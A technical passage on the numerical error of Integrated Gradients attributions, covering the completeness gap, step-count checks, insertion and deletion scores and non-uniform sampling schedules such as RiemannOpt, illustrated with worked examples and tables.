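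For large networks of that kind, the obstacles are time and memory. Finding the pieces for 100 paths took 21 seconds on the small CIFAR-10 network, 183 on the medium one and 616 on the large one, not counting the time to compute gradients for IG. On large networks for ImageNet, a much bigger photograph collection, Sotoudeh and Thakur needed over an hour, mostly because of very large max-pooling layers. Storing the activations at thousands of breakpoints often took hundreds of gigabytes of memory, so their program splits the path into parts when necessary. *Riemann Sum Optimization* gives a figure of about 14,000 gradients per image for large models. That matches the average for the largest CIFAR-10 network, so it may be too low for ImageNet networks.

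### The completeness gap and its blind spot

A user without exact attributions still knows what they should add up to. The completeness gap is

$$\left|\sum_i \hat a_i - \big(F(x) - F(x')\big)\right|,$$

where $\hat a_i$ is the computed attribution of feature $i$. Most papers divide it by the size of the output difference and give a percentage. The check is cheap, since it needs only the outputs at the input and the baseline.

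Feng and colleagues prove that this gap is the quadrature error of one particular integral. All features share the same sample points $\alpha_k$ and weights $w_k$, so the computed attributions add up to

$$\sum_i \hat a_i = \sum_k w_k \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha_k(x-x')\big) = \sum_k w_k\, h(\alpha_k).$$

Here $h(\alpha)$ is the rate at which the output changes along the path, so the gap is the quadrature rule's error on the integral of $h$. Feng and colleagues state the result for the right-endpoint rule, but the same steps work for any rule with shared points and weights.

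The function $h$ sums the contributions of all features, so it can be easy to integrate even when the individual gradients are not. If $e_i$ is the error in the attribution of feature $i$, the gap is $|\sum_i e_i|$ and the total error is $\sum_i |e_i|$. The gap is never larger than the total error, but it can be much smaller because positive and negative errors cancel. *Riemann Sum Optimization* acknowledges this but still uses the gap, arguing that very inaccurate attributions will have large gaps on average.

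The function $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 - x_2^2$ shows how badly this can go for a single input. Let the baseline be $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,1)$. At position $\alpha$ the gradient is $(2\alpha, -2\alpha)$, so the exact attributions are 1 and −1. The right rule with $m$ steps gives

$$\hat a_1 = \frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m \frac{2k}{m} = 1 + \frac1m, \qquad \hat a_2 = -1 - \frac1m.$$

These attributions add up to zero, which equals the output difference, so there is no gap for any $m$. Yet each attribution is off by $1/m$. With five steps they are 1.2 and −1.2, and with one step they are 2 and −2, twice the correct size. There is no gap because the output is 0 along the entire path, so $h$ is zero everywhere and every rule integrates it exactly. The relative gap is undefined because the output difference is zero, but adding a third feature, with $F = x_1^2 - x_2^2 + x_3$, makes it defined. Moving $x_3$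 from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, and the rule gives $x_3$ an attribution of exactly 1. The relative gap is then 0%, while the errors in the first two attributions remain.

The results for CIFAR-10 are consistent with this kind of cancellation. Sotoudeh and Thakur chose their sample counts so that the attributions approximately added up, but the attributions were still wrong by 24% to 45%. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If their errors all had the same size and independent random signs, the gap would typically be about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ times a single error. The total error would be 3,072 times a single error, so the gap would be less than 2% of the total error. Real errors aren't independent, because all the features share the same sample points, so the actual ratio could be higher or lower.

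A large gap is more informative than a small one. If the target is IG, a gap above the level of rounding error proves that at least some attributions are wrong. This doesn't hold for targets that lack completeness, such as SmoothGrad's average slopes or the weighted integrals of Kamalov and colleagues, because more samples generally can't remove their gap.

Even methods that satisfy completeness are hard to compare by their gaps. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) changes the path to respect causal relations between features, which adds a second numerical approximation. On a data set with 6,941 features, its median gap was 0.0675, compared with 0.0033 for IG. The paper argues that this is expected and doesn't indicate a worse attribution. That is reasonable with respect to the choice of target, but the method's attributions are still further from summing to the correct total. In a separate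 test on synthetic data, the gap roughly halved whenever the number of steps doubled, as expected of a first-order method, but the test couldn't separate the errors from the two approximations.

### The 5% rule and comparisons between step counts

Later papers set a 5% limit on the completeness gap, based on the accuracy that Sundararajan and colleagues mentioned. One of them, *GNN-VIEW* (2026), presents a tool for inspecting weather models. For the 50 predictions with the highest errors, the tool's default of four steps recovered a median of 96% of the output difference. Because the gap sometimes exceeded 5%, the paper suggests eight steps for users with a graphics processor.

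The gap can become small well before the individual contributions stabilize. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* examined 16,384 routes from one hidden unit to the output of a digit classifier, on 1,012 images of the digit 3. With eight steps, the gap for the whole network was below 1%, but every contribution along those routes was exactly zero on 179 images. With 16 steps this happened on only 38 images, so for at least 141 images the zeros came from using too few steps. The ranking of the strongest routes stabilized at about 64 steps, when it shared more than 90% of its top entries with the 512-step ranking on the vast majority of images.

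The same paper found slower convergence for ViT-B, a transformer. For photographs of pill bottles, the gap was 1.8% with 128 steps, 0.9% with 256 and 0.2% with 512. With 512 steps, the gap was 0.05% for mailbags and 1.1% for convertibles. These gaps are for the average attribution over each class, so errors from different images can also cancel, and the gap on a single photograph may be larger.

Comparing each score separately at two step counts avoids the cancellation between features. *Chemical Substructure Representations for Hierarchical Learning in Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2026), which explains the predictions of two networks for porous crystals, applies the 5% limit to such a comparison. It counts a score as stable if moving from $m$ to $n$ steps changes it by no more than 5% of its value at $n$ steps, plus $10^{-4}$ electronvolts to allow for scores near zero. It also measured gaps.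 At 256 steps, between 96% and 99% of them were within 5%, depending on the network and the version of IG, and at 512 steps more than 99% were.

The change after doubling the steps is a useful estimate of the remaining error when the error shrinks smoothly. If the error with $m$ steps is $c/m$, doubling the steps changes the score by $c/m - c/(2m) = c/(2m)$, which equals the remaining error. For $x_1^2 - x_2^2$, going from 5 to 10 steps changes the first attribution from 1.2 to 1.1, which fails a 5% test. Going from 10 to 20 steps changes it from 1.10 to 1.05, which just passes and leaves an error of about 5%.

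Comparing estimates at two step counts can fail in a ReLU network, because the error depends on where the jumps in the gradient fall. The earlier saturating example had a jump one third of the way along the path and an exact attribution of 1. The left rule gives 1.2 with both five and ten steps, so the estimate looks stable even though it is 20% too high. The completeness gap reveals the error here because there is only one feature, so errors can't cancel between features. It makes sense to use both checks, as the study of porous crystals did.

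*GNN-VIEW* compares step counts by correlation instead. Four-step attributions correlated well with eight-step ones, and the same held for larger counts. However, correlation ignores a common scale factor. For $x_1^2 - x_2^2$, the one-step attributions of 2 and −2 correlate perfectly with the exact values of 1 and −1. For a forecast of Hurricane Laura, the paper treats the 64-step result as ground truth because it recovers 99.99% of the output difference. That figure alone doesn't justify the conclusion, but the agreement between successive step counts makes it more plausible.

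### Exact attributions in polynomial networks

Feng and colleagues avoid these checks by designing the network so that a known number of points gives the exact integral. They start from a standard graph network, in which each node adds up its neighbours' features and then applies weights, normalisation and a ReLU. They replace the ReLU with $z + \theta z^2$, where $\theta$ is a learned number, and replace the normalisation with multiplication by learned constants.

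Of these operations, only the new activation can raise the degree of a polynomial, and it can at most double the degree. After $L$ blocks, each partial derivative therefore has degree at most $2^L - 1$ along the path, which is why $2^{L-1}$ Gauss–Legendre points are enough.

In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the completeness gap fell to rounding level with eight points. A small gap alone wouldn't prove that every attribution was right, since errors in different features could cancel, but the degree bound applies to each feature separately, which rules this out. Depth is the main restriction, because ten blocks would need 512 points and repeated squaring can make the values inside the network very large. The researchers therefore kept their networks fairly shallow.

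### Insertion and deletion scores

Many papers judge attributions by a different kind of test, which removes or adds pixels and watches the network's output. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the two standard versions for images. The deletion score removes pixels in order of their attributions, highest first, and records the probability of the predicted class after each removal. A good attribution should make the probability collapse early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion score starts from an image without the relevant information and restores the highest-scored pixels first, and here a larger area is better. With $L$ stages, both areas are averages,

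$$\frac1L\sum_{k=1}^{L} p\big(x^{(k)}\big),$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the altered image at stage $k$ and $p$ is the class probability.

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that restoring the top pixels is the same as removing all the others. Insertion therefore equals deletion in reverse order, provided that both tests change one pixel at a time and use the same replacement values. Petsiuk and colleagues use different values for the two tests. They start insertion from a heavily blurred image, because the classifier might classify an oval patch of restored pixels on a plain background as a balloon. For deletion they set pixels to a constant value, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

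Both scores depend only on the order of the pixels. For $x_1^2 - x_2^2$, the right rule ranks $x_1$ above $x_2$ with any number of steps, so the scores are the same with one step as with a thousand, even though the one-step attributions are twice their exact values.

A less accurate attribution can score better. The table shows an example using the left rule with increasing numbers of steps, where the class probability is $F = 0.1x_1 + 0.2x_2 + 0.6x_1^2x_2$, the baseline is $(0,0)$ and the input is $(1,1)$.

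| Steps | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ | Completeness gap | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Exact | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

With three or more steps, the order is correct but both scores get worse. Most of the effect of $x_1$ depends on $x_2$ being present. IG gives $x_1$ credit for that joint effect, but restoring $x_1$ alone raises the probability only to 0.1, and restoring $x_2$ alone raises it to 0.2. The scores measure how well an order works for adding or removing features one at a time, and the best order for that isn't always the order of the exact IG values.

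Insertion scores often improve with more steps. *Strengthening Interpretability* (2024) found this on InceptionV3 with 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and attributes it to the finer approximation of the integral. *Riemann Sum Optimization* likewise assumes that the true attribution will generally score better than a noisy estimate, though it acknowledges that the insertion score wasn't designed to measure distance from the integral. The assumption is plausible for averages over many images when only the number of steps changes. It doesn't help when the methods estimate different quantities. *IDGI* (2023), for example, differs from IG in that it divides the change in output at each step among the pixels in proportion to their squared gradients. It raised the insertion score of every IG-type method it was applied to, in one case from 0.329 to 0.457 on DenseNet201. Its attributions also add up exactly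 to the total change in output with any number of steps, so neither the insertion score nor the completeness gap measures its distance from IG.

Removal tests can also miss differences in sampling error. On the polynomial networks, Feng and colleagues compared exact attributions with ordinary IG using 50 points. They measured how much the predicted probability fell when they scrambled the features of either the top-ranked nodes or all the other nodes, and the two sets of attributions scored almost the same. In *GNN-VIEW*, the gradient at the input multiplied by the input also did well on a deletion test. With a zero baseline, this product is the IG estimate given by the right-endpoint rule with a single step. Four steps usually recover most of the output difference, so the weather model seems to be close to linear along the path, and the error of a single step may have been small anyway.

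Another difficulty with altering images, raised by Sundararajan and colleagues in 2017, is that a network's score might drop simply because it has never seen an image with pixels missing. They found no empirical test that could separate this effect from a fault in the network or in the attribution method, so they turned to axioms. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* reports deletion scores with both black and blurred replacements and argues that agreement between them is more informative than either score alone. Sampling error doesn't depend on the replacement, because it is the distance between two lists of numbers that are fixed before any pixel is removed.

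## Placing more points where the gradient changes

An image classifier's output often rises mostly on a short stretch of the path. *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (Bhat and Raychowdhury, 2023) gives an example from the image network InceptionV3, where the class probability reached 0.83 a quarter of the way from the black baseline to the photograph and ended at 0.89. An even grid puts three quarters of its points on the rest of the path, where the probability changes little.

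Moving points towards the stretch where the gradient changes most does not change the target, as long as each gradient is weighted by the width of its interval. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) notes that moving faster or slower along a fixed path leaves the exact integral unchanged, so any difference must come from using finitely many steps. Drawing the baseline at random from the path, as Kamalov and colleagues do, changes the target even when the draws are uniform, because it weights the gradient at each position by the probability that the drawn baseline lies before that position.

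### The best density of points

Suppose the left rule uses intervals of different widths $h_k$. As with equal intervals, each one contributes an error of about half the slope of the gradient $g$ times the width squared. Adding these up gives the approximate bound that *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* uses:

$$\text{error} \;\lesssim\; \tfrac12\sum_k |g'(\alpha_k)|\,h_k^2 .$$

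To find the best widths for $m$ points, let $\rho(\alpha)$ be the number of points per unit length near position $\alpha$, so that $h = 1/\rho$. A short stretch $d\alpha$ contains $\rho\,d\alpha$ intervals, each contributing $\tfrac12|g'|/\rho^2$. The bound becomes

$$\frac12\int_0^1 \frac{|g'(\alpha)|}{\rho(\alpha)}\,d\alpha, \qquad \text{with } \int_0^1\rho(\alpha)\,d\alpha = m .$$

One extra point near $\alpha$ lowers this bound by about $\tfrac12|g'|/\rho^2$. At the best density this reduction is the same everywhere, because otherwise moving a point from where it is small to where it is large would lower the bound further. So $|g'|/\rho^2$ is constant, and the best density is proportional to $\sqrt{|g'|}$. Equivalently, $|g'|h^2$ is the same in every interval. *The information-theoretic complexity of differentiable functions* (2026) imposes that condition in a different approximation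 problem and also gets widths proportional to $1/\sqrt{|f'|}$.

The square root matters a lot, for example when the gradient's slope has size 81 on the first tenth of the path and 1 on the rest.

| Density proportional to | Share of points in the first tenth | Bound from the first tenth | Bound from the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a constant (even grid) | 10% | $4.05/m$ | $0.45/m$ | $4.50/m$ |
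| $\lvert g'\rvert$ | 90% | $0.45/m$ | $4.05/m$ | $4.50/m$ |
| $\sqrt{\lvert g'\rvert}$ | 50% | $0.81/m$ | $0.81/m$ | $1.62/m$ |

If the slope of $g$ is never zero, a density proportional to $|g'|$ gives the same bound as an even grid, $\tfrac{1}{2m}\int|g'|$. A density proportional to $\sqrt{|g'|}$ gives $\tfrac{1}{2m}\big(\int\sqrt{|g'|}\big)^2$, which is never larger. How much smaller it is depends on how concentrated the changes in $g$ are. If the slope has constant size on a tenth of the path and is close to zero elsewhere, the bound can fall almost tenfold, but if the slope has the same size everywhere, the bound stays the same. In both cases it still shrinks as $1/m$.

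All features share the same sample points but have different gradients, so a schedule has to use some average of $|g'|$ over features. In a ReLU network, the gradient changes in jumps rather than smoothly. Under the left rule, a jump of height $J$ at a random position in an interval of width $h$ causes an average error of $Jh/2$. If the jumps on some stretch have a total height of $V$ per unit length, an interval there contains jumps totalling $Vh$ on average, and their errors add up to at most $\tfrac12Vh^2$. This is the earlier expression with $V$ in place of $|g'|$, so the square-root density also suits a network with many small jumps.

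When the gradient has a single large jump, searching for it works far better than any fixed density of points. *A Review of Error Estimation in Adaptive Quadrature* (2010) describes the standard method, which estimates the error in each interval, splits the interval with the largest estimate, and repeats until the total is small enough. In the earlier ReLU example with a jump one third of the way along, computing the gradient at both ends and then halving the interval that contains the jump ten times narrows its location to an interval of width 1/1,024. The error in the attribution is then at most 0.003, compared with up to 0.25 for a left rule with twelve evenly spaced points. This advantage shrinks when thousands of features have jumps all along the path, since no one interval accounts for most of the error. Each split also depends on the gradients computed before it, so a graphics processor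 can't compute all the gradients at once.

### Allocating steps by the change in output

Bhat and Raychowdhury's scheme avoids this delay by planning all the points before computing any gradients. It has two stages:

1. Divide the path into a few equal intervals and compute the class probability at every boundary. This takes only forward passes: five for four intervals.
2. Share out the $m$ steps in proportion to the square root of the probability's change in each interval, run ordinary IG with even steps inside each one, and add up the results.

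Suppose there are 28 steps to divide among four intervals, in which the probability changes by 0.81, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.01. The square roots of these changes are 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, so the intervals get 18, 4, 4 and 2 steps. Dividing the steps in proportion to the changes themselves would give the first interval about 25 steps, the next two one each and the last none. Bhat and Raychowdhury tried this linear allocation and found that it left almost no steps for the flat regions, so they took the square root. This practical reason agrees with the bound, under which linear allocation gives no improvement.

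They tested the scheme on InceptionV3 with ImageNet photographs and counted the steps needed to bring the completeness gap below a threshold. The scheme needed 2.7 times fewer steps than an even grid at a threshold of 0.02, and 3.6 times fewer at 0.005. The running time, including the forward passes of the first stage, fell by factors of 2.6 and 3.6. Those passes took 0.2% to 3.2% of the total. Using more intervals reduced the gap up to eight intervals, but beyond that the gap grew again because some intervals got very few steps.

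The scheme takes the square root of the change in the output, whereas the bound requires the square root of the change in the gradient. Where the output rises in a straight line, for example, the gradient along the path is constant and one point is enough, but the scheme puts many points there. When the output levels off exponentially, the two changes are proportional, because the slope of an exponential is proportional to its height. Outputs that rise quickly and then saturate roughly follow this pattern, so for them the change in output is a reasonable substitute for the change in gradient.

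It is a poor substitute when features have effects that cancel. Consider $F = x_1^2 - x_2^2 + \min(4x_3, 1)$ with baseline $(0,0,0)$ and input $(1,1,1)$. The first two terms cancel along the whole path, so the output changes only in the first quarter, where $x_3$ raises it from 0 to 1. If every interval must have at least one step, the scheme would divide 28 steps among four equal intervals by putting 25 in the first and one in each of the others. The left rule then gives $x_1$ an attribution of 0.81 instead of 1, while an even grid of 28 steps gives 0.96. The errors in $x_2$ are equal and opposite to those in $x_1$, and $x_3$ is exact both times, so the completeness gap is zero in both cases and does not reveal the fivefold increase in error.

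Something similar seems to happen in real classifiers. For one photograph in *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021), the output's rate of change was close to zero from about 30% of the way along the path to the end, but the gradients were still large. Individual pixels can therefore accumulate attribution on a part of the path where an output-based schedule places few points. Bhat and Raychowdhury's step counts show that their scheme works well for the sum of the attributions, but they are weaker evidence that each pixel's score is accurate.

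### Is the baseline in that comparison too weak?

Bhat and Raychowdhury's printed formula for ordinary IG sums $m+1$ gradients, at $\alpha = 0, 1/m, \dots, 1$, each with weight $1/m$. The weights add up to $1 + 1/m$ instead of 1, so even for a linear model the result is too high by a fraction $1/m$. Their uneven scheme runs "uniform IG within each interval", which, taken literally, repeats this error in every interval. The error would make the uneven scheme look better than it is if only the even grid had it.

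To see the net effect, suppose the output along the path is $1 - e^{-10\alpha}$, which reaches 92% of its final value after a quarter of the path, much like the output for the photograph at the start of this section. The table gives the number of steps needed for a completeness gap of at most 0.02, with at least one step in every interval.

| Rule | Even grid | Four intervals, square-root allocation | Ratio |
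|---|---|---|---|
| Printed formula ($m+1$ gradients, each with weight $1/m$) | 252 | 133 | 1.9 |
| Left | 252 | 113 | 2.2 |
| Trapezoid | 21 | 13 | 1.6 |

The printed formula equals the left rule plus $g(1)/m$. Here the output has saturated, so $g(1)$ is almost zero and the extra term adds almost no error to the even grid. The formula adds more error to the uneven scheme, which counts the gradient at each inner boundary twice. On saturated outputs, the formula therefore makes the uneven scheme's advantage look smaller than it is. It would make the even grid look worse only if the output were still changing quickly at the input.

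The choice of a one-sided rule matters more. In this smooth example, an even grid with the trapezoid rule needs 21 steps, far fewer than the uneven scheme needs with either of the other rules. The difference would be much smaller on InceptionV3, a ReLU network. Sotoudeh and Thakur saved only 17% to 39% of the samples on their CIFAR-10 networks by switching to the trapezoid rule. With a trapezoid baseline, the reported factor of 2.7 to 3.6 would probably have been smaller but still above 1.

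### One schedule for every image

RiemannOpt, the method in *Riemann Sum Optimization*, chooses sample points using the change in the gradient itself. It first computes gradients at 128 evenly spaced points along the path for each of 200 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. It then estimates $g'$ for each pixel by dividing the difference between neighbouring gradients by the distance between their sample points. Averaging the absolute values over all pixels and photographs gives a single curve of $|g'|$ along the path. RiemannOpt uses this curve to search numerically for the points that minimise the bound, and reuses those points for every later image.

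The preparation takes 25,600 gradients. After that, no image needs further preparation, and a graphics processor can handle all the points together because they are known in advance. One schedule can work for many images only if their gradients change in similar places. *Riemann Sum Optimization* checked this by eye on several photographs and found that the curves of gradient change had similar shapes. For IG on InceptionV3, they peak about a tenth of the way from black, where the picture becomes bright enough to recognise. The paper suggests that the position of the peak depends on training, because InceptionV3 was trained on images with randomly altered brightness.

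The paper tested RiemannOpt with IG and two related methods on about 40,000 photographs. Blur IG follows a path from a heavily blurred copy of the image to the sharp original. Guided IG, the method of Kapishnikov and colleagues, chooses its path as it goes. The table gives the relative completeness gap, so 0.7 means the sum of the attributions missed the output difference by 70%.

| Method | Points | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
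|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | even | 0.708 | 0.374 | 0.166 | 0.066 |
| IG | optimised | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.123 | 0.065 |
| Blur IG | even | 0.886 | 0.554 | 0.268 | 0.114 |
| Blur IG | optimised | 0.269 | 0.123 | 0.058 | 0.041 |
| Guided IG | even | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.725 | 0.612 |
| Guided IG | optimised | 0.666 | 0.731 | 0.711 | 0.610 |

Blur IG gains the most from optimised sample points. Sixteen of them do as well as 64 evenly spaced ones, which is the basis for the paper's claim of a fourfold reduction in points. *Strengthening Interpretability* points out that an image on the Blur IG path hardly changes until the last tenth or so of the steps, when it suddenly sharpens. An even grid therefore wastes most of its points on near-identical blurred images. Part of the gain comes from correcting Blur IG's poorly chosen blur schedule.

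For IG, the optimised points cut the gap by 43% with 16 points, 26% with 64 and 2% with 128. The bound doesn't predict this decline, since it gives the same percentage at every step count, probably because it doesn't account for the signs of the errors. If the output is flat at both ends of the path, its rate of change rises from near zero and later falls back. The left rule underestimates while the rate rises and overestimates while it falls, and with equal intervals these errors almost cancel once the points are close enough together. Unequal intervals weight the two errors differently, so they cancel less fully. Consistent with this explanation, each doubling beyond 32 points cuts the even grid's gap by more than half and the optimised points' gap by slightly less than half.

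RiemannOpt is worthwhile for IG only when there are many images and few points per image. An even grid needs nearly 32 points to match 16 optimised ones, so each image saves about 14 gradients, and these savings make up for the preparation after somewhat under 2,000 images. A gap of 40% is also far above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, and neither schedule quite reaches 5% even with 128 points.

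### Why Guided IG barely improves

Guided IG's gap is still 61% with 128 points, regardless of where they are placed. In theory it should have no gap, because Kapishnikov and colleagues integrate the gradient along a continuous path from baseline to input, which guarantees completeness, but the path depends on the sample points.

At each step, the algorithm computes one gradient. It then takes the pixels that haven't yet reached their final values and moves only the 10% with the smallest absolute derivatives towards the photograph. With $T$ steps, each step must cover $1/T$ of the total distance, measured as the sum of all pixel changes. If the chosen pixels reach their final values before the step has covered that distance, the algorithm picks the next 10% using the same gradient. The aim is to avoid large, irrelevant gradients that add noise to the attribution.

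The number of steps can change the path. Let $F = 2x_1^2 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, and suppose each step moves only the feature with the smaller derivative. The gradient is $(4x_1 + x_2,\; 1 + x_1)$, so $x_1$ has the smaller derivative at the baseline and moves first. With infinitely many steps, $x_1$ would stop at one third, where the two derivatives are equal, then $x_2$ would move to 1, and $x_1$ would finish last. With two steps, $x_1$ goes straight to 1 before the algorithm computes another gradient.

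| Steps | Value of $x_1$ when $x_2$ starts to move | Computed attributions | Exact attributions for that path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 2.5 and 1.5 |
| Limit | 0.33 | 2.67 and 1.33 | 2.67 and 1.33 |

The output rises by 4, so the gap is 50% of that rise with two steps and 25% with four. The last column also changes because a different step count leads to a different path, and each path has its own exact attributions. For Guided IG, the number of steps therefore affects both the sampling error and the quantity that the sum approximates.

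The example also suggests why the gap is so large. Each step multiplies a long move by a derivative that the algorithm selected because it was small. In the two-step run, $x_1$ moves its whole distance with a derivative of zero, although the output rises by 2 along the way. In a photograph, thousands of pixels move like this at once.

*Riemann Sum Optimization* suggests that the changing path may explain RiemannOpt's failure here. RiemannOpt's bound assumes a fixed path, but in Guided IG every new set of points produces a new path, so the estimated curve of $|g'|$ no longer applies. In the experiment, going from 16 to 32 optimised points increased the gap from 0.666 to 0.731. Kapishnikov and colleagues advise using more steps and a smaller fraction of pixels per step to get closer to the true Guided IG. They used 200 steps, which can't run in parallel for a single image because each depends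 on the one before. They also describe a version that limits how far the path can stray from the straight line by forcing it through fixed anchor points on that line.

The same sensitivity may explain why Guided IG produced very different maps for the same image on a GPU and a CPU in *Strengthening Interpretability*. Tiny rounding differences could change which pixels fall in the lowest 10%, and the two paths would then diverge.

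### Small gains on insertion scores

Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, tested uneven points on plain IG with the network ResNet101, and the result looks at first like evidence against them. They had designed their adaptive sampling algorithm for integrated decision gradients, a method with a different target. The algorithm evaluates the output at 50 evenly spaced positions, then distributes 50 gradient evaluations over the intervals in proportion to the rise in output. Each gradient's weight is the width of its interval divided by the number of points in it. In one of the paper's examples, 31 of the 50 points fall in the first fifth of the path.

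| Method | Points | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | even | 0.513 | 0.167 |
| IG | adaptive | 0.532 | 0.146 |
| Integrated decision gradients | even | 0.546 | 0.135 |
| Integrated decision gradients | adaptive | 0.586 | 0.110 |

Walker and colleagues conclude that adaptive points don't meaningfully improve IG. They argue that IG weights all gradients equally, so those from the saturated part of the path still dominate the result. This would be expected if the points are weighted correctly, because a saturated stretch then contributes its full share of the integral however few points it contains.

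This result is compatible with the large reductions in the completeness gap, mainly because sampling error in IG hardly affects insertion scores. Two of the studies used InceptionV3 and correctly classified ImageNet photographs, so their figures can be compared. *Riemann Sum Optimization* reports that the relative gap fell by about 80%, from 0.374 to 0.066, when the even grid grew from 32 to 128 points. Over the same range, *Strengthening Interpretability* found that IG's insertion score rose by about 5%, from 0.129 to 0.135. The rise of 0.019 in the ResNet101 experiment is therefore small in itself, but not small for a change that only reduces sampling error.

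*Visual-TCAV* (2024), which attributes a classifier's output to concepts instead of pixels, also found that rankings barely changed with fewer steps. On each network tested, the rank correlation between its 20-step and 300-step results was above 0.998. Each concept score combines many gradients, so rankings of single pixels are probably less stable. Someone who needs only a ranking of concepts has little reason to optimise the points.

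Linear allocation may also have limited the benefit of adaptive points in Walker and colleagues' test. By the bound above, allocating points in proportion to the change does no better than an even grid, at least when the output and the gradient change in the same places. An interval with less than 1% of the total rise also rounds down to zero points, and the published pseudocode has no rule for this case. If the program skips such intervals, it omits part of the saturated stretch from the integral, and the result is no longer exactly IG. The better deletion score could then come partly from computing a different quantity.

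The two studies with large gains are harder to reconcile with each other. On the same network, Bhat and Raychowdhury's advantage grew as they tightened the threshold, but RiemannOpt's advantage for IG had vanished by 128 points. With even grids, errors shrank slightly faster than $1/m$ in both studies, so the difference must lie mostly in the uneven schedules. Bhat and Raychowdhury fit their schedule to each photograph, whereas RiemannOpt uses an average one. An average schedule may be accurate enough to place 16 points where the gradient changes most, but too imprecise to improve on an even grid that is already dense. Neither study tested this explanation, and neither compared individual pixel scores with exact values or with a much longer run.

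### Alternatives in newer work

Several papers from 2026 keep the sample points evenly spaced and change their weights instead. *IG-Lens* (2026), which divides a transformer's output probability among its layers, weights each step by the change in output across it, as IDGI does. *IG-Lens* says that the step count therefore no longer affects accuracy. This is true of its layer scores, because each one is the difference between the outputs at the two ends of a segment, but the scores of individual features within a segment would still depend on where the gradients were computed.

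Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, also distribute the output change at each step, using weights that stay close to equal unless some gradients are much larger than others. Their method therefore estimates a different quantity from IG. They use 200 evenly spaced steps for all the path methods they compare and call this standard practice. Their method beats the others by an average of only 0.44% in ranking-based tests, but by much more in stability tests.

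Other work divides its points unevenly among several paths. *XU-RS* gave five of its 128 reference inputs four times as many points as the others, so it used 28% of the points it would have needed to give every reference the larger number. Nobody ran that larger calculation, so it is unknown whether the uneven division reduced accuracy. When *Causal Integrated Gradients* averages over several baselines, it favours more points per path over more baselines, because it has to estimate the direction of its curved paths from neighbouring points.

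The square-root rule extends to such problems. For a path made of straight edges, *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* bounds the error on an edge of length $\ell$ by $L\ell^2/(2m)$, where $m$ is the number of steps on that edge and $L$ is an upper limit on how fast the gradient changes along it. For a fixed total number of steps, the sum of these bounds is smallest when each edge gets steps in proportion to $\ell\sqrt{L}$. If the gradient changes four times as fast on one edge as on another of the same length, the first edge should get twice as many steps. The values of $L$ are unknown for a real network, but a coarse first pass could estimate them from the differences between gradients at neighbouring points, as RiemannOpt does along a single path.

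## When uneven sampling changes the quantity being estimated

Let $F = 1.2x_1 + x_2^2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. At position $\alpha$ the gradient is $(1.2, 2\alpha)$, so IG gives $x_1$ an attribution of 1.2 and $x_2$ an attribution of 1. Now suppose a scheme draws its points at random with density $2\alpha$, which favours positions near the input, and takes a plain average of the gradients. The derivative for $x_1$ is the same everywhere, so $x_1$ still gets 1.2. But $x_2$ gets

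$$\int_0^1 2\alpha \cdot 2\alpha \, d\alpha = \tfrac43 \approx 1.33,$$

and the ranking flips. Drawing more points doesn't help, because 1.33 is the target of this scheme. The two attributions also sum to 2.53, although the output rises by only 2.2.

Dividing each gradient by the sampling density at its point restores IG on average. For $x_2$ the correction is exact, since every draw contributes $2\alpha/2\alpha = 1$. For $x_1$ a draw contributes $1.2/(2\alpha)$, which averages 1.2 but has infinite variance because draws very close to the baseline get very large weights. Weighting each point by the width of its interval avoids this problem.

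Several methods leave out the correction on purpose, because their designers think that some parts of the path deserve more weight than others.

### Weights fixed in advance

The simplest such method multiplies the gradient at each position by a chosen weight $g(\alpha)$ inside the IG integral. *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification* proves that the result keeps several of IG's properties. For example, a feature the network ignores still gets zero attribution, and the method is still linear, meaning that the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their attributions.

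The paper tests the weight $e^\alpha$ on a network that grades brain scans for dementia. With this weight, gradients at the input count 2.7 times as much as those at the baseline. The resulting maps highlight regions that the paper describes as clinically meaningful, but the paper shows no ordinary IG maps for comparison, so it is unclear whether the weight made any difference. The average of $e^\alpha$ over the path is 1.72, so for a linear model every attribution would be 72% too large.

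Kamalov and colleagues show that random baselines lead to the same kind of weighting. In their method, path-sampled IG, the baseline is a random point on the line from the original baseline to the input, and the attribution is the average of IG over these baselines. If the random baseline lies at position $s$, IG covers only the rest of the line:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_s^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

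The gradient at position $\alpha$ therefore counts only when $s$ is smaller than $\alpha$. The probability of this is $G(\alpha)$, the cumulative distribution function of $s$, so the average over all baselines is a single weighted integral:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 G(\alpha)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

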